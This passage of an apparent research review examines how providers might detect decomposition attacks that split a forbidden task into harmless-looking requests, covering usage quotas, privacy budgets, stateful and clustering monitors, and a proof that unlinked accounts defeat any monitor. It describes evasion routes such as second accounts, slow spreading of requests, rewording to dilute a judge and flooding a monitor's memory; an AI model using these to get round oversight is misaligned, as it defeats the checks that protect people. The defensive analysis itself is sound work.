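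The weights also apply to matched benign requests, so the cap can burden a legitimate user more than an attacker. An attacker who needs twelve virology answers would use 120 units and finish on the third day. A virologist who asks 40 questions in an ordinary working day would need 400 units, so one day's questions would take eight days. She would face this delay for as long as she did this work, whereas the attacker would face it only once. A provider could exempt professionals whose identity it has checked, but much of the protection would then depend on the identity check.

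If a quota refills, a patient attacker can always finish a harmful task by spreading the requests over time, so limiting total usage requires a quota that never refills.

### Audits and budgets in statistical databases

People who run databases of personal information have faced a version of this problem for decades. A company might let researchers ask for total salaries but not for anyone's individual salary. A researcher could then ask for the total salary of all 20 employees, followed by the total for everyone except the director. Both questions are allowed, but subtracting the second answer from the first gives the director's salary.

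One defence is query auditing, in which the system logs the questions it has answered and checks each new one against the log. For questions that ask for totals, the check is exact. The system represents each question as a row of ones and zeros, with a one for every person included in the total. With three people, subtracting (0, 1, 1) from (1, 1, 1) leaves (1, 0, 0), which isolates the first person. The system refuses a question if its row could be combined with earlier rows to leave a nonzero entry for one person and zeros for everyone else.

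Refusals can also reveal information. Suppose the system has revealed that the highest salary among Ann, Ben and Cat is 50,000, and someone then asks for the highest among Ben and Cat. If that figure is also 50,000, the system can answer safely. If it is lower, answering would reveal that Ann earns 50,000, so the system refuses. Anyone who knows this rule can therefore work out Ann's salary from the refusal.

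Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and three co-authors introduced in 2006, puts a number on what each answer reveals. The system adds random noise to its answers. Let M be the method of answering, and let D and D′ be any two databases that differ in one person's record. The method is ε-differentially private if, for every set of possible answers O,

P[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ O].

One person's record can therefore change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. A smaller ε protects people better but requires more noise. Answers with losses ε₁, ε₂, …, εₖ have a combined loss of at most ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₖ. The operator can set a limit on the total, called the privacy budget, and stop answering once the limit is reached. With a budget of 1 and a loss of 0.1 per answer, a researcher gets ten answers, which together can change the probability of any result by a factor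 of at most e, or about 2.7. The limit on leakage from permitted answers in the previous section has a similar form.

A language model provider would struggle to copy either method. The database operator knows what to protect and how answers combine, because the secrets are individual entries and the arithmetic is addition and subtraction. The provider has no general rule for deciding when a set of answers amounts to a forbidden result, and no agreed way to calculate how much of a budget an answer about virus proteins should use up. A budget that never refilled would eventually lock out every regular user, including the virologist.

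Even if the system measured exactly how much of a budget each request should use, a separate budget for each account would fail if the account holders worked together. In the salary example, one user can ask for the total of all 20 salaries and another for the total of the 19, and they can subtract to find the remaining salary. Each account's log contains a single harmless question, so an audit of either account finds nothing. With differential privacy, ten accounts with a budget of 1 each can have a combined loss of 10, which weakens the guarantee from a factor of 2.7 to a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

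Database operators can avoid this by counting every answer against one budget, no matter who asks. The US Census Bureau did this for its 2020 census, dividing a total budget among the statistics it planned to publish. That works when the operator can choose the questions in advance. If a provider shared one budget among millions of strangers, it would have to stop answering a popular question for everyone once the budget ran out, including the caravan owner asking how to hang a small curtain.

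## Tracking what one account gathers across sessions

Unlike a usage cap, a stateful monitor can assess whether an account's requests together form a forbidden task. On a real account, the father's five questions might be mixed in with hundreds of others about recipes, tax and football, so the main design decision is what the monitor should keep.

### Reading one conversation as it grows

Within a single conversation, a monitor can keep the full history of requests. Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues proposed such a monitor in *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (2025). After each new request, a small language model reads the conversation so far and estimates whether the requests together serve a harmful goal.

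*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* turned Chen and colleagues' 582 split harmful tasks into full agent transcripts and tested 17 monitor set-ups on these and other attacks. The table gives the split-task results for four of the set-ups, all of which use the open-weight model Gemma 4. Each monitor was allowed to flag at most 10% of the harmless transcripts.

| What the monitor judges | AUC | Recall | First flag at the right time |
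|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message alone | 0.90 | 78% | 33% |
| The whole conversation, for the intent behind the requests | 0.96 | 96% | 17% |
| The whole conversation, for the agent's latest action | 0.95 | 94% | 43% |
| Passages that another model call picks out of the conversation | 0.95 | 93% | 50% |

Monitors had clearly higher recall when they read the whole conversation, and they kept an AUC of at least 0.90 on split tasks even with a model of only 2 billion parameters. However, the 10% limit on false alarms is far too loose for a live service, since it would allow one in ten harmless sessions to be flagged.

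The last column depends on the benchmark's "harm window", which opens when the agent first commits to a harmful action and closes with the tool call that completes the attacker's goal. A monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls inside the window. In one 72-message transcript, the agent drafts a fraudulent email at message 14, announces at message 25 that it will send it, and mails stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A flag on the draft is too early because an unsent draft harms nobody, and a flag at message 71 is too late.

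Nearly all the lost credit came from early flags, often on preparatory steps. Early flags are a problem because ordinary users take many of the same steps for other reasons. But the harm window works better for agents than for questions and answers. If a person collects harmless answers and combines them elsewhere, the harmful act never appears in the transcript, so the provider can stop it only by acting before any harm is visible. The boundaries are also somewhat uncertain. When models from two companies marked where harm began in the same 40 transcripts, they chose the same message in 27.

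Monitors also flagged many conversations in which the agent refused. The researchers created these by cutting transcripts off at the first harmful step and adding a refusal there. Monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of them on most models. The benchmark counts those flags as errors, but a provider that keeps a record of each account might reasonably treat a refused request as evidence about the account's owner.

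A monitor can also keep a few running scores for a conversation. In *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026) measure how far a conversation has moved from its opening subject, how much sensitive information it has brought together, and whether the model has begun to refuse less. A weighted average of the three scores had an AUC of only about 0.60. On gradually escalating attacks written by people, a small model trained on synthetic conversations reached 0.92, but Qwen3Guard, an existing filter that reads the full conversation, reached 0.997.

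Mishra and colleagues also found a flaw in an older test set, which measures how well detectors distinguish gradual attacks from direct ones. Every gradual attack in it had three user messages and every direct attack had one, so a program that only counted messages would have scored perfectly.

### Choosing what to remember

If a monitor rereads everything after each message, the amount it has to read grows quickly. Over 400 messages of equal length, it reads the equivalent of 80,200 messages. A monitor for a whole account therefore usually keeps only part of the history, and any method of choosing that part can lose a piece of a split task.

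| What the monitor keeps | What it needs in advance | How it loses a piece |
|---|---|---|
| The most recent requests | Nothing | Newer requests push it out |
| A running summary | A rule for what is worth noting | The summary leaves it out |
| The most suspicious messages | A way to score suspicion | Other messages score higher |
| An inventory of capabilities | An expert-written list | The list does not include it |

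ChatGPT already uses running summaries for a different problem. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier conversations that suggest a risk of suicide, self-harm or violence. A model trained for safety reasoning writes them. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. In tests spanning several conversations, the summaries and related training improved GPT-5.5 Instant's rate of safe responses by 52% in cases of harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. OpenAI did not give the rates themselves, so it is unclear how often responses are still unsafe. In ordinary chats, users had no meaningful preference between answers with and without the summaries.

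OpenAI says it may explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity. Split tasks would be harder to summarise. A wish to hurt a colleague is worth noting as soon as someone expresses it, but a question about a small curtain becomes worth noting only after the questions about the frame and the lighting.

Brown and colleagues tested two of the other designs on simulated users with between 10 and 400 earlier requests. The simpler one gave a judge model the user's most recent requests, about 30 in all. It worked when half of an attacker's requests were pieces of forbidden tasks, but failed when harmless requests greatly outnumbered the pieces, because the pieces were no longer among the requests the judge received.

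Their main defence kept the most suspicious requests:

1. A version of Llama Guard 3, trained on examples of the attack, scores every request.
2. The monitor keeps the 30 requests with the highest scores, however old they are.
3. When a new request arrives, a judge model reads the 30 in order of suspicion and labels the user harmful or benign.
4. If the label is harmful, the provider refuses the user's later requests.

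The history is complete for any user with 30 requests or fewer, so a twelve-request task on a new account would fit in full. However, the test used ready-made histories and did not measure how many pieces an attacker would obtain before the first flag.

The benefit depended on which model did the judging. With the trained Llama Guard, the AUC rose only from 0.76 for single requests to 0.79 for users. With Llama 3 70B, a larger general-purpose model, it rose from 0.71 to 0.86. A model that scores single requests well may still be poor at identifying what thirty of them have in common.

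Even so, more than four in five of the buffer's flags were false alarms. The researchers set each method to catch 90% of attacks and measured precision, the share of flags that are correct. When one request in ten was harmful, precision was 16% for checking single requests and 19% for the buffer. When one in 400 was harmful, precision fell to 0.4% for single requests but only to 18% for the buffer.

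Its precision also stayed at 17% when only one request in 4,000 was harmful, which is suspiciously high. If those histories also had at most 400 requests, most of the attackers' histories would have contained no harmful request. The 17% may therefore partly reflect how common attackers were in the test.

The buffer works only if pieces of a forbidden task look at least slightly more suspicious than the user's other requests. Many pieces in the research do, but a piece identical to a matched benign request looks no more suspicious than that request. If the father had also asked which household cleaners are dangerous to mix, that question would rank as more suspicious than any of his questions about the puppet theatre.

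### When more history makes detection worse

Models can now read very long texts, so a provider might give a judge model the account's entire log instead of selecting messages from it. Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, compared this with judging each session alone and with judging only 50 high-ranking messages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the judge in all three.

The test had 26 attacks spread over sessions and 28 harmless scenarios. Half of the harmless ones resembled attacks, for example a long run of routine approvals followed by one more approval request. For a second version, a stronger model reworded sessions that the judge had flagged so that they read like authorised work, but it kept details such as links and file names. The harmless scenarios stayed the same.

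| What the judge reads | Attacks caught, original wording | Attacks caught, reworded | False alarms, ordinary work | False alarms, work resembling an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each session alone | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| The entire log | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| The 50 selected messages | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

The whole log never filled more than 15% of the text the judge could read at once, so the judge had the full record of the attacks it missed. In six of the reworded attacks, the judge flagged at least one session when it read that session alone but flagged nothing when it read the whole log. Azarafrooz attributes this to dilution, in which a few odd sessions look like noise in a long record of apparently authorised work. Reading the whole log did help with some of the best-hidden attacks. Of the 12 reworded attacks in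 which no single session looked wrong to the judge, it caught five when it read the whole log.

With so few scenarios, the differences between the three methods could be chance, and Azarafrooz advises treating every figure as a rough indication. All the data were synthetic, and one company's models did both the judging and the rewording. Many of the attacks target a company's own agent, for instance by planting instructions in its memory, and don't involve a customer collecting harmless answers. The results are therefore more useful for comparing types of memory than for predicting how many split tasks a provider would catch.

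### An inventory of capabilities

*Magnet* keeps a list of what each user has obtained and discards the rest. It argues that nobody can tell which harmless-looking answer will matter until the others arrive, so a monitor should not have to rank them in advance. It looks only at what the model produced, because users can easily change the reasons they give.

The method has four steps:

1. Experts choose the attacks they want to detect and list the capabilities that each one requires, such as a web form that collects passwords.
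2. After each session, a language model reads the assistant's output and marks every capability on the list with 1 if the output provided it and 0 if not. For session j, this row of marks is the vector vⱼ.
3. The monitor joins the user's vectors with the logical operation OR, which gives 1 if any of its inputs is 1. The inventory after m sessions is V = v₁ ∨ v₂ ∨ … ∨ vₘ.
4. The monitor flags the user when the inventory contains a set fraction of the capabilities required for any listed attack.

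Suppose again that the forbidden project is a puppet theatre. The experts list four capabilities for it and set the threshold at three quarters. The father asks about the curtain in one session, about the frame and the curtain again in the next, and about lighting in the third.

| | Parting curtain | Folding frame | Overhead lighting | Secure buttons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
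| Session 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Session 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Inventory | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

After the second session he has two of the four capabilities, and the monitor does nothing. After the third he has three, which reaches the threshold, and the monitor flags him. Asking about the curtain twice did not raise his count, and a hundred sessions about football wouldn't either, because a row of zeros leaves the inventory unchanged. A reviewer can see exactly why the monitor flagged him, which is harder when a judge model gives a single verdict on thirty messages.

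The researchers compared Magnet with two other detectors on 336 scenarios. One judged each session separately. The other used a ranked selection of messages, as Azarafrooz proposed, but kept the 20 closest in meaning to the listed attacks. All three used Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are high. Magnet's precision is calculated here from its F1 and recall.

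| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session judged separately | 96.2% | 44.6% | 61.0% |
| Ranked selection of 20 messages | 94.5% | 72.0% | 81.8% |
| Magnet | about 95% | 75.0% | 84.0% |

Keeping either kind of record across sessions made a large difference, and the two kinds performed about the same. If half of the 336 scenarios were attacks, Magnet caught 126 of the 168 attacks and the ranked selection caught 121, a gap that could easily be chance.

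The case for Magnet's design depends more on a second test, in which the researchers copied one attack session many times within the same history. With 25 copies, the ranked selection's recall fell from 59% to 43%, because the copies took up its 20 places, while Magnet's fell from 73% to 66%. But with 15 copies, the ranked selection caught more attacks than Magnet, 71% to 62%. Removing duplicates before ranking might also solve much of the problem.

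### What a balanced test hides

Magnet's precision was 95% in a test where attacks were as common as harmless use. A provider could trust nearly every flag only if attacks were that common among its own users. Magnet's figures correspond to six false alarms in 168 harmless scenarios, a false positive rate of about 3.6%.

Suppose a service has a million accounts and 100 of them belong to attackers. At the same rates, Magnet would catch 75 attackers and wrongly flag about 35,700 other users, so only about one flag in 480 would be correct. This is why *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* reports, instead of F1, recall at a fixed false positive rate, which does not change with the number of attackers.

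The false-alarm rate on a real service could be higher or lower than 3.6%. The harmless scenarios came from public ChatGPT conversations and failed attack attempts. The real rate could be lower because the failed attempts are probably harder to clear than ordinary traffic. It could be higher because the public conversations are a general sample, and the users most at risk of a false alarm are those whose work overlaps with a listed attack, such as a web developer who may build login forms, write password-reset emails and set up servers in the same week.

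False alarms should also become more common as an account ages, because the inventory never shrinks. Suppose an ordinary user has a 1% chance in each session of picking up each of the four puppet-theatre capabilities, independently of the others. The chance of holding at least three is 0.3% after 10 sessions and 53% after 100. The caravan owner who once asked about a small curtain may later want a folding table and a reading lamp, and would look just like the father. A provider could let old marks expire, but an attacker who worked slowly enough would never reach the threshold.

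Shared accounts collect the common capabilities on the list fastest. If a tutoring service sends all its pupils' questions under one account, that account may collect every one of them in a day. An inventory of a shared account is useful only if the service labels each request by end user.

### Unlisted tasks and second accounts

Magnet can detect only attacks that experts have already broken down into parts. Its researchers compare it to signature-based detection, in which security software looks for known threats. They tested it only on their own fixed versions of two attacks, so the results give little evidence about whether it would catch an attacker who splits the same task differently or pursues one that nobody listed.

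The other designs depend on the same kind of knowledge, but less obviously. A judge model could recognise a puppet theatre that was on no list if it were shown the right questions. But something has to choose those questions, and a suspicion score learned from known attacks may miss the pieces of a new one. Keeping the most recent requests avoids this problem because it doesn't require knowing what is dangerous, but it also loses older requests the fastest.

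Using a second account is a simpler way to defeat all of these designs. Suppose the father asks about the curtain and the frame on his own account, and about the lighting and the buttons on his wife's. The inventories are (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). Each covers half of the list, which is below the threshold of three quarters, although together they cover all of it. A better judge or a longer memory would not help, because each account's record contains only two of the four pieces.

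*Magnet* leaves the problem of attackers who switch accounts to future work. Brown and colleagues argue that switching has drawbacks for the attacker, who has to set up each new account, may need another way to pay or to pass verification, and may create unusual patterns that the provider can notice. How much these drawbacks protect the provider depends on whether it can link the accounts.

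## Linking related requests across accounts

When the father splits his questions between his own account and his wife's, the provider could connect the accounts through an identity link, such as a shared payment card or home network. It could also use a content link by noticing that the questions all serve one project, which requires no information about the account holders.

Identity links and content links lead to different mistakes. An identity link would connect the couple even if the wife only asked about tax, and a shared network address could connect everyone at a university. A content link would still work if the father had borrowed a stranger's account, but it might also add the caravan owner's question about a small curtain to his project.

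The simplest way to link requests by identity is a common user ID, which *Magnet* uses. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), about companies that copied its models by training on the models' answers, lists shared payment methods, coordinated timing, network addresses and request metadata as other links between accounts. It also describes linking accounts by content, when hundreds of them send variations of one prompt. Three research systems rely almost entirely on content, so they can work even when the accounts have nothing else visible in common.

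### Clustering requests as they arrive

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown et al., 2026) presents a distributed attack, in which a supervising model directs GPT-5.2 agents in separate contexts, and a monitor to catch it. On ten hard computer security exercises, gpt-oss-120b solved none alone and about 37% as the agents' supervisor. GLM-5, a stronger supervisor, solved 90% both alone and with the same disguised attack.

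An ordinary monitor that read one context at a time caught the distributed attack only about 20% of the time at modest false positive rates, but it caught nearly every attack that gave the pieces to one agent in a single conversation. On average, it caught the single-conversation attacks while the agent was still gaining access, whereas the distributed attack could carry out essentially the whole break-in before the monitor caught it.

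The new monitor handles each request in five steps:

1. An ordinary monitor reads the request in its own context and gives it a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. An embedding model turns the text into a vector e, a list of numbers. Texts with similar content get similar vectors.
3. The monitor compares e with the centre cⱼ of every existing cluster by calculating the dot product e · cⱼ, which is higher when the two are more alike. The request joins the cluster with the highest value, or starts a new cluster if even that value is below a threshold.
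4. The cluster stores the request with its score, removes duplicates and ranks its contents by suspicion.
5. If the request is fairly suspicious, or the cluster has gathered enough evidence, a second judge model reads the request together with the cluster's most suspicious earlier entries. It then allows or refuses the request.

A cluster has enough evidence when several entries exceed a minimum score and the sum of the highest scores exceeds a threshold. Suppose the top three scores must add up to more than 1.2. A request that scores 0.5 would not trigger a review in an empty cluster. If the cluster already contained scores of 0.4 and 0.45, the total would be 1.35, and the second judge would read all three requests.

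The second judge is instructed to treat matching evidence from several sessions as stronger than repetition within one session. This is useful for detecting an attacker with many accounts, but unrelated users who happen to want the same thing also produce matching evidence across sessions.

A provider could run this on live traffic because few requests reach the second judge, which takes the most computation. Finding a request's cluster takes little, since the monitor compares the request with the clusters' centres and not with every earlier request. If a service has sorted a million requests into 1,000 clusters, a new request needs 1,000 comparisons instead of a million. Regrouping all the requests from scratch by comparing each pair would take about 500 billion comparisons. In the tests, the monitor added negligible delay for about 99% of traffic, while the rest had to wait for the second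 judge.

### Results in simulated traffic

Brown and colleagues hid 50 distributed attacks among harmless conversations from coding agents and web tasks, and repeated the test five times with new harmless samples. Both monitors used the same judge model, GPT-4.1 mini. An attack counted as caught if the monitor refused any harmful request in any of its conversations. The false positive rate was the share of harmless conversations in which the monitor refused at least one request.

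| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Clustering | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Clustering | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 85% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Clustering | 85% | 4.30% |

The 20% figure for the ordinary monitor comes from a separate test and is not comparable with the figures in the table. Clustering gave a clear improvement at both traffic levels, but the task became harder as harmless traffic grew. At a recall of around 85%, false positives were at most about 3% when harmless conversations outnumbered harmful ones ten to one, and 4.30% at a hundred to one. The ratio on a real service could be far higher.

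The clustering monitor also caught attacks earlier. Its time to detection was 25.4 harmful steps at a setting where it caught 85% of campaigns, compared with 37.2 for the ordinary monitor at a setting where it caught 68.3%. A missed campaign counts at its full length, so some of this improvement comes from missing fewer campaigns rather than stopping the same ones sooner.

The harmless conversations were mostly general software and web work, so the test gives little evidence about how often the monitor would refuse a security professional who needs the same help as the attacker. According to the second judge's instructions, the policy may block legitimate defensive work.

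Brown and colleagues then gave six red-teamers two months to attack successive versions of the monitor. The red-teamers could see its suspicion scores and clusters, and made more than 100,000 attempts under 1,159 user IDs. They found that pieces of one attack could end up in neighbouring clusters, which delayed the review, and that ambiguous requests could stay in memory too long and cause false alarms. The final version consults several related clusters and ranks their contents more carefully.

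The monitor caught 82% of the sessions in which the red-teamers tried to mislead its second judge. It also caught ordinary jailbreaks, though it was not designed to, because the red-teamers reused variants of the same attempt under different user IDs. Brown and colleagues still concluded that an attacker who worked hard enough to hide the evidence could complete part of a task.

### Matching requests by purpose

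Clustering by content works only if the embedding model places the pieces of an attack close together. The father's questions about a curtain and about buttons have little in common, and a general embedding model would group the curtain question with other people's questions about curtains.

Liao and colleagues trained an embedding model to match questions by purpose. They started with MiniLM, a general model with only 22 million parameters, and fine-tuned it on pairs of questions from the same split task alongside questions from other tasks. This moved the vectors of each pair closer together and pushed the others away. After such training, questions about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration should have similar vectors, because someone building a robot needs all three.

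The model IntentAlign-MiniLM searches a bank of earlier questions for the few closest to each new one. A separate guard model then checks whether the group serves a harmful goal. The search does not use account labels, so the bank can include questions from many accounts.

The first test used tasks that had not appeared in training. It measured how many of a task's other pieces were among the ten closest results.

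| Embedding model | Original wording | Reworded questions |
|---|---|---|
| MiniLM before the extra training | 69% | 53% |
| Best larger model tested | 72% | 59% |
| IntentAlign-MiniLM | 77% | 65% |

The best larger model had more than 25 times as many parameters, so training for the right kind of similarity mattered more than size. Better retrieval also helped the guard model, Llama 3.1 8B. With five retrieved questions, it recognised 76.5% of harmful tasks from reworded pieces, compared with 68.9% when the original MiniLM retrieved them. When the researchers supplied pieces they knew came from the same task, it recognised 77.5%, so better retrieval could have added very little, and most of the missed tasks were the guard model's mistakes.

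In another test, Liao and colleagues hid the pieces among 50,000 real ChatGPT questions. IntentAlign-MiniLM's closest result still came from the right task about 96% of the time. This fell to 77% when the researchers added five similar questions from other tasks for each piece. When they also added the pieces of 24 more tasks, the five embedding models tested had a correct closest result for 51% to 62% of the pieces of harmful tasks, compared with 88% to 96% for harmless ones.

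A few similar questions therefore did more damage than many unrelated ones, and on a real service matched benign requests would supply plenty of similar questions. Liao and colleagues warn that the system could combine unrelated users' questions into what looks like a harmful plan. They suggest using it to choose cases for further examination, not as a complete defence.

### Carrying a decision over to later requests

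Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TwinGate*, assume that the provider has no reliable information about who sent a request, not even which session it came from. Their system keeps one record for the whole service and uses two small embedding models:

1. The first model represents what a request literally asks. If an earlier request is close enough by this measure, TwinGate gives the new request the same decision and stops.
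2. Otherwise, the second model represents the request's likely purpose. If any earlier request is close enough by this measure, TwinGate refuses the new one.
3. If neither model finds a match, TwinGate allows the request. After every decision, it stores both vectors and the outcome.

The first step protects popular harmless questions. Thousands of people may ask how to hang a small curtain, and the second model could mistake the repetitions for pieces of an attack. However, if TwinGate wrongly refuses the first person who asks about the curtain, it will also refuse everyone who later asks in nearly the same words. It will likewise answer the father if it has answered the caravan owner.

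To train the second model, the researchers gave it harmful tasks together with their pieces. For each item i in a harmful task, the training reduced the loss

Lᵢ = −(1/|P(i)|) × Σ_{p∈P(i)} log [exp(zᵢ · z_p / τ) / Σ_{j≠i} exp(zᵢ · z_j / τ)].

Here z is a request's vector, P(i) is the set of other requests from the same task as request i, and j runs over all the other requests in the training batch. The constant τ determines how much differences in similarity matter. The loss is small when request i is more similar to the others from its task than to the rest of the batch. Suppose the batch contains one other request from the task, with a similarity to i of 0.8, and one harmless request, with a similarity of 0.2. If τ is 0.1, the loss is about 0.002. If the two similarities were swapped, it would be about 6.

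Harmless requests appear only in the sum over j, so the training pushes them away from harmful pieces without pulling them towards one another. Leaving them unclustered matters because people ask harmless questions for many unrelated reasons. When the researchers trained a version that also clustered harmless requests, its performance collapsed.

TwinGate refused at least one piece in more than 76% of harmful tasks that were not in its training data, with a false positive rate below 0.2%. The first refusal came at request 2.65 on average, so the attacker had usually received one or two answers before it. Requiring three earlier matches instead of one reduced recall to 51%. Against an automated attacker that kept trying, TwinGate reduced the success rate from 99% to 9%, or to 18% when the attacker knew the second model's exact weights. But Sun and colleagues found that TwinGate stopped no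 attacks at its chosen setting in a harder test that included matched benign requests.

Comparing TwinGate's false positive rate with the clustering monitor's 1.47% also makes TwinGate look better than it is, because its rate is measured per request instead of per conversation. If TwinGate wrongly refused 0.2% of harmless requests and its errors were independent, a harmless conversation with ten requests would have about a 2% chance of at least one wrongful refusal.

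*TwinGate* also proves a limit on how many pieces an attacker can submit without any two of them matching. Let R be the angular radius of the region containing requests useful for the task, r the smallest angle between two requests that avoids a match, and d the region's number of dimensions. If r is small, the number of pieces is at most

(2R / r)^d.

If R equals r and d is 20, the limit is 2²⁰, or more than a million pieces. A split task may need only four pieces, so the theorem offers little protection unless the region is very small or has few dimensions.

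TwinGate is fast because it never calls a large model. On four GPUs, the processors that usually run AI models, it handled more than 1,700 requests a second, compared with about 200 for guard models on the same machine. Memory is a tighter constraint. One 40-gigabyte GPU held six million earlier requests, which is less than an hour of traffic at that speed. TwinGate could merge similar requests and store only a quarter as many entries with little loss of accuracy, which would extend the record to about four hours. A provider this busy would need a much larger store to catch a task spread over weeks.

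### How few flags are correct

At a false positive rate of 1.47%, the clustering monitor would wrongly refuse something in 14,700 of every million harmless conversations. How many of its flags are correct depends on how common attacks are. Let I be an attack and A an alarm. Bayes' theorem gives the probability that an alarm is correct as

P(I | A) = P(I) × P(A | I) / [P(I) × P(A | I) + P(not I) × P(A | not I)].

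P(A | I) is the recall, which was 65.8% for the monitor, and P(A | not I) is the false positive rate, which was 1.47%. The table uses these values and counts each caught campaign as one correct flag.

| Campaigns per million harmless conversations | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 6,580 | 14,700 | 31% |
| 1,000 | 658 | 14,700 | 4.3% |
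| 100 | 66 | 14,700 | 0.45% |
| 10 | 7 | 14,700 | 0.04% |

With 100 campaigns, about one flag in 224 (0.45%) is correct. Catching all 100 would raise that share only to 0.68%. For half the flags to be correct at the same recall, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.007%, less than 1/200 of the rate in the test.

For decades, computer security has had the problem that when attacks are rare, false alarms can outnumber real ones. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small network that logs a million records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. Even if a detector caught all 20, it would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be correct. Axelsson expected security officers to start ignoring all alarms if too many were false.

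A provider could make a weak content link more useful by combining it with an identity link, because strangers whose requests fall into the same cluster will rarely share a payment card. Suppose it acts on a flag only when the accounts involved share a card, and that this is true of half the caught campaigns and one in 1,000 of the false flags. With 100 campaigns per million harmless conversations, about 33 correct flags and 15 false ones would remain. The share of correct flags would rise from 0.45% to 69%, but the provider would no longer act on the half of caught campaigns whose organisers had kept their accounts' payment details separate.

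## What no monitor can do when accounts cannot be linked

If an attacker's accounts share no payment card, network address or timing pattern, the provider can judge them only by their requests. Sun and colleagues proved that even a perfect monitor then cannot reliably stop split tasks without also refusing many ordinary users who ask for the same pieces. The proof does not depend on how the monitor works, so it also applies to future monitors.

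### Two worlds with the same traffic

Suppose a curtain, a frame and some lighting are enough to make a puppet theatre, and three new accounts each ask about one of these. In one case, the father owns all three accounts and takes the answers to his garage. In the other, the accounts belong to a caravan owner, a market trader and a photographer who have never met. Everything the provider can see, including the wording, order and timing of the requests, is the same in both cases.

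Any monitor has to act the same way in both worlds. It receives the same first request, so it makes the same decision. (If it decides partly at random, suppose the same random numbers come up.) The history before the second request is then also the same, so the second decision is too, and so on. If the monitor answers all three questions, the father gets his puppet theatre in the first world. If it refuses the third, it stops him in the first world but also refuses a photographer in the second.

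More computation does not help the provider tell the two worlds apart, whether it drafts each answer before deciding to release it, uses ten judge models, or keeps training the monitor on live traffic. Sun and colleagues showed that any signal computed from the same traffic is the same in both worlds, so the provider cannot use it to tell who combines the answers. The provider needs independent evidence, such as a verified identity or a record of what happened to the answers.

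If a provider cannot link accounts, any set of them could belong to one person. To be certain of stopping every attack, the provider would have to choose at least one piece of each forbidden task and refuse it to everyone.

### The price when each piece gets one attempt

Few providers would accept that, so Sun and colleagues worked out how much protection a monitor can give if it may wrongly refuse only a limited number of requests. Their ideal monitor has the service's full history, unlimited computing power and a perfect guide to which piece each request would supply, but it does not know who pools the answers. A real monitor working from the same traffic can do no better, since the ideal one could copy its decisions. The attacker gets one attempt at each piece, and nothing visible distinguishes his requests from the matched benign ones.

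Suppose 10 other people ask about the curtain, 20 about the lighting and 30 about the frame. The monitor cannot distinguish the father's curtain question from the other 10, so it is as likely to block each of theirs as his. Stopping him for certain means refusing at least 10 harmless requests, because the curtain is the piece the fewest other people ask about. If the provider will tolerate only two wrongful refusals on average, the monitor's best policy is to refuse each curtain question with a probability of 20% and allow all other requests. The father then succeeds 80% of the time.

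For any number of tasks, the lowest attack success that a monitor can achieve is

ASR = max(0, 1 − B/D).

ASR, the attack success rate, is the chance that the attacker obtains every piece of the task that the monitor protects least well. B is the average number of harmless requests that the monitor blocks. D is the number of harmless requests it would have to block to stop every task. For each task, we count ordinary users' requests for the piece that the fewest of them want, and D is the sum of these counts. In the example, B is 2 and D is 10.

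Sun and colleagues' main set contains 91 tasks with 365 pieces. If one ordinary user asks for each piece, full protection requires the monitor to block one benign request per task, so D is 91, or 24.9% of the 365 matched benign requests. If the provider limits wrongful blocks to 1% of these requests, B is 3.65 and the attack still succeeds 96% of the time.

The formula assumes that the monitor makes one random choice for all the tasks. Suppose it protects ten tasks and can block each with a probability of at most 50%. If it chose separately for each task, an attacker who needs any one of the ten would succeed 99.9% of the time. With one shared choice, the attacker's chance falls to 50%, and the average number of wrongful refusals stays the same.

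Ordinary demand for the pieces is usually uneven, so a monitor can reduce wrongful refusals by blocking the less popular ones. Sun and colleagues collected 11,393 matched benign requests for the 365 pieces, with between 10 and 53 for each piece. A monitor could stop every task by blocking only its least popular piece, which would wrongly refuse 1,998 of the matched requests, or 17.5%. Stopping only the quarter of tasks that require the fewest wrongful refusals would wrongly refuse 2.2%. Overlap between tasks also helps, because blocking a shared piece stops several tasks at once. When 80% of the pieces were shared, stopping every task meant wrongly refusing 13.4%.

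### Regular customers and newcomers

The 17.5% figure applies when every ordinary request appears to come from a new user. A provider that cannot link the attacker's accounts may still be able to recognise its other users when they return.

Suppose nearly all questions about small curtains come from one upholstery firm with a long-standing account. The monitor could refuse the first curtain question from any account it has not seen before and allow that account's later ones. The firm would have one question refused, while the father, asking once from a new account, would get no answer. In Sun and colleagues' data, if the ordinary users of each piece form a recognisable group, this policy wrongly refuses one request for each of the 91 tasks, or 0.8% of the 11,393 matched requests. The requests are the same as in the 17.5% case, and only the account labels differ.

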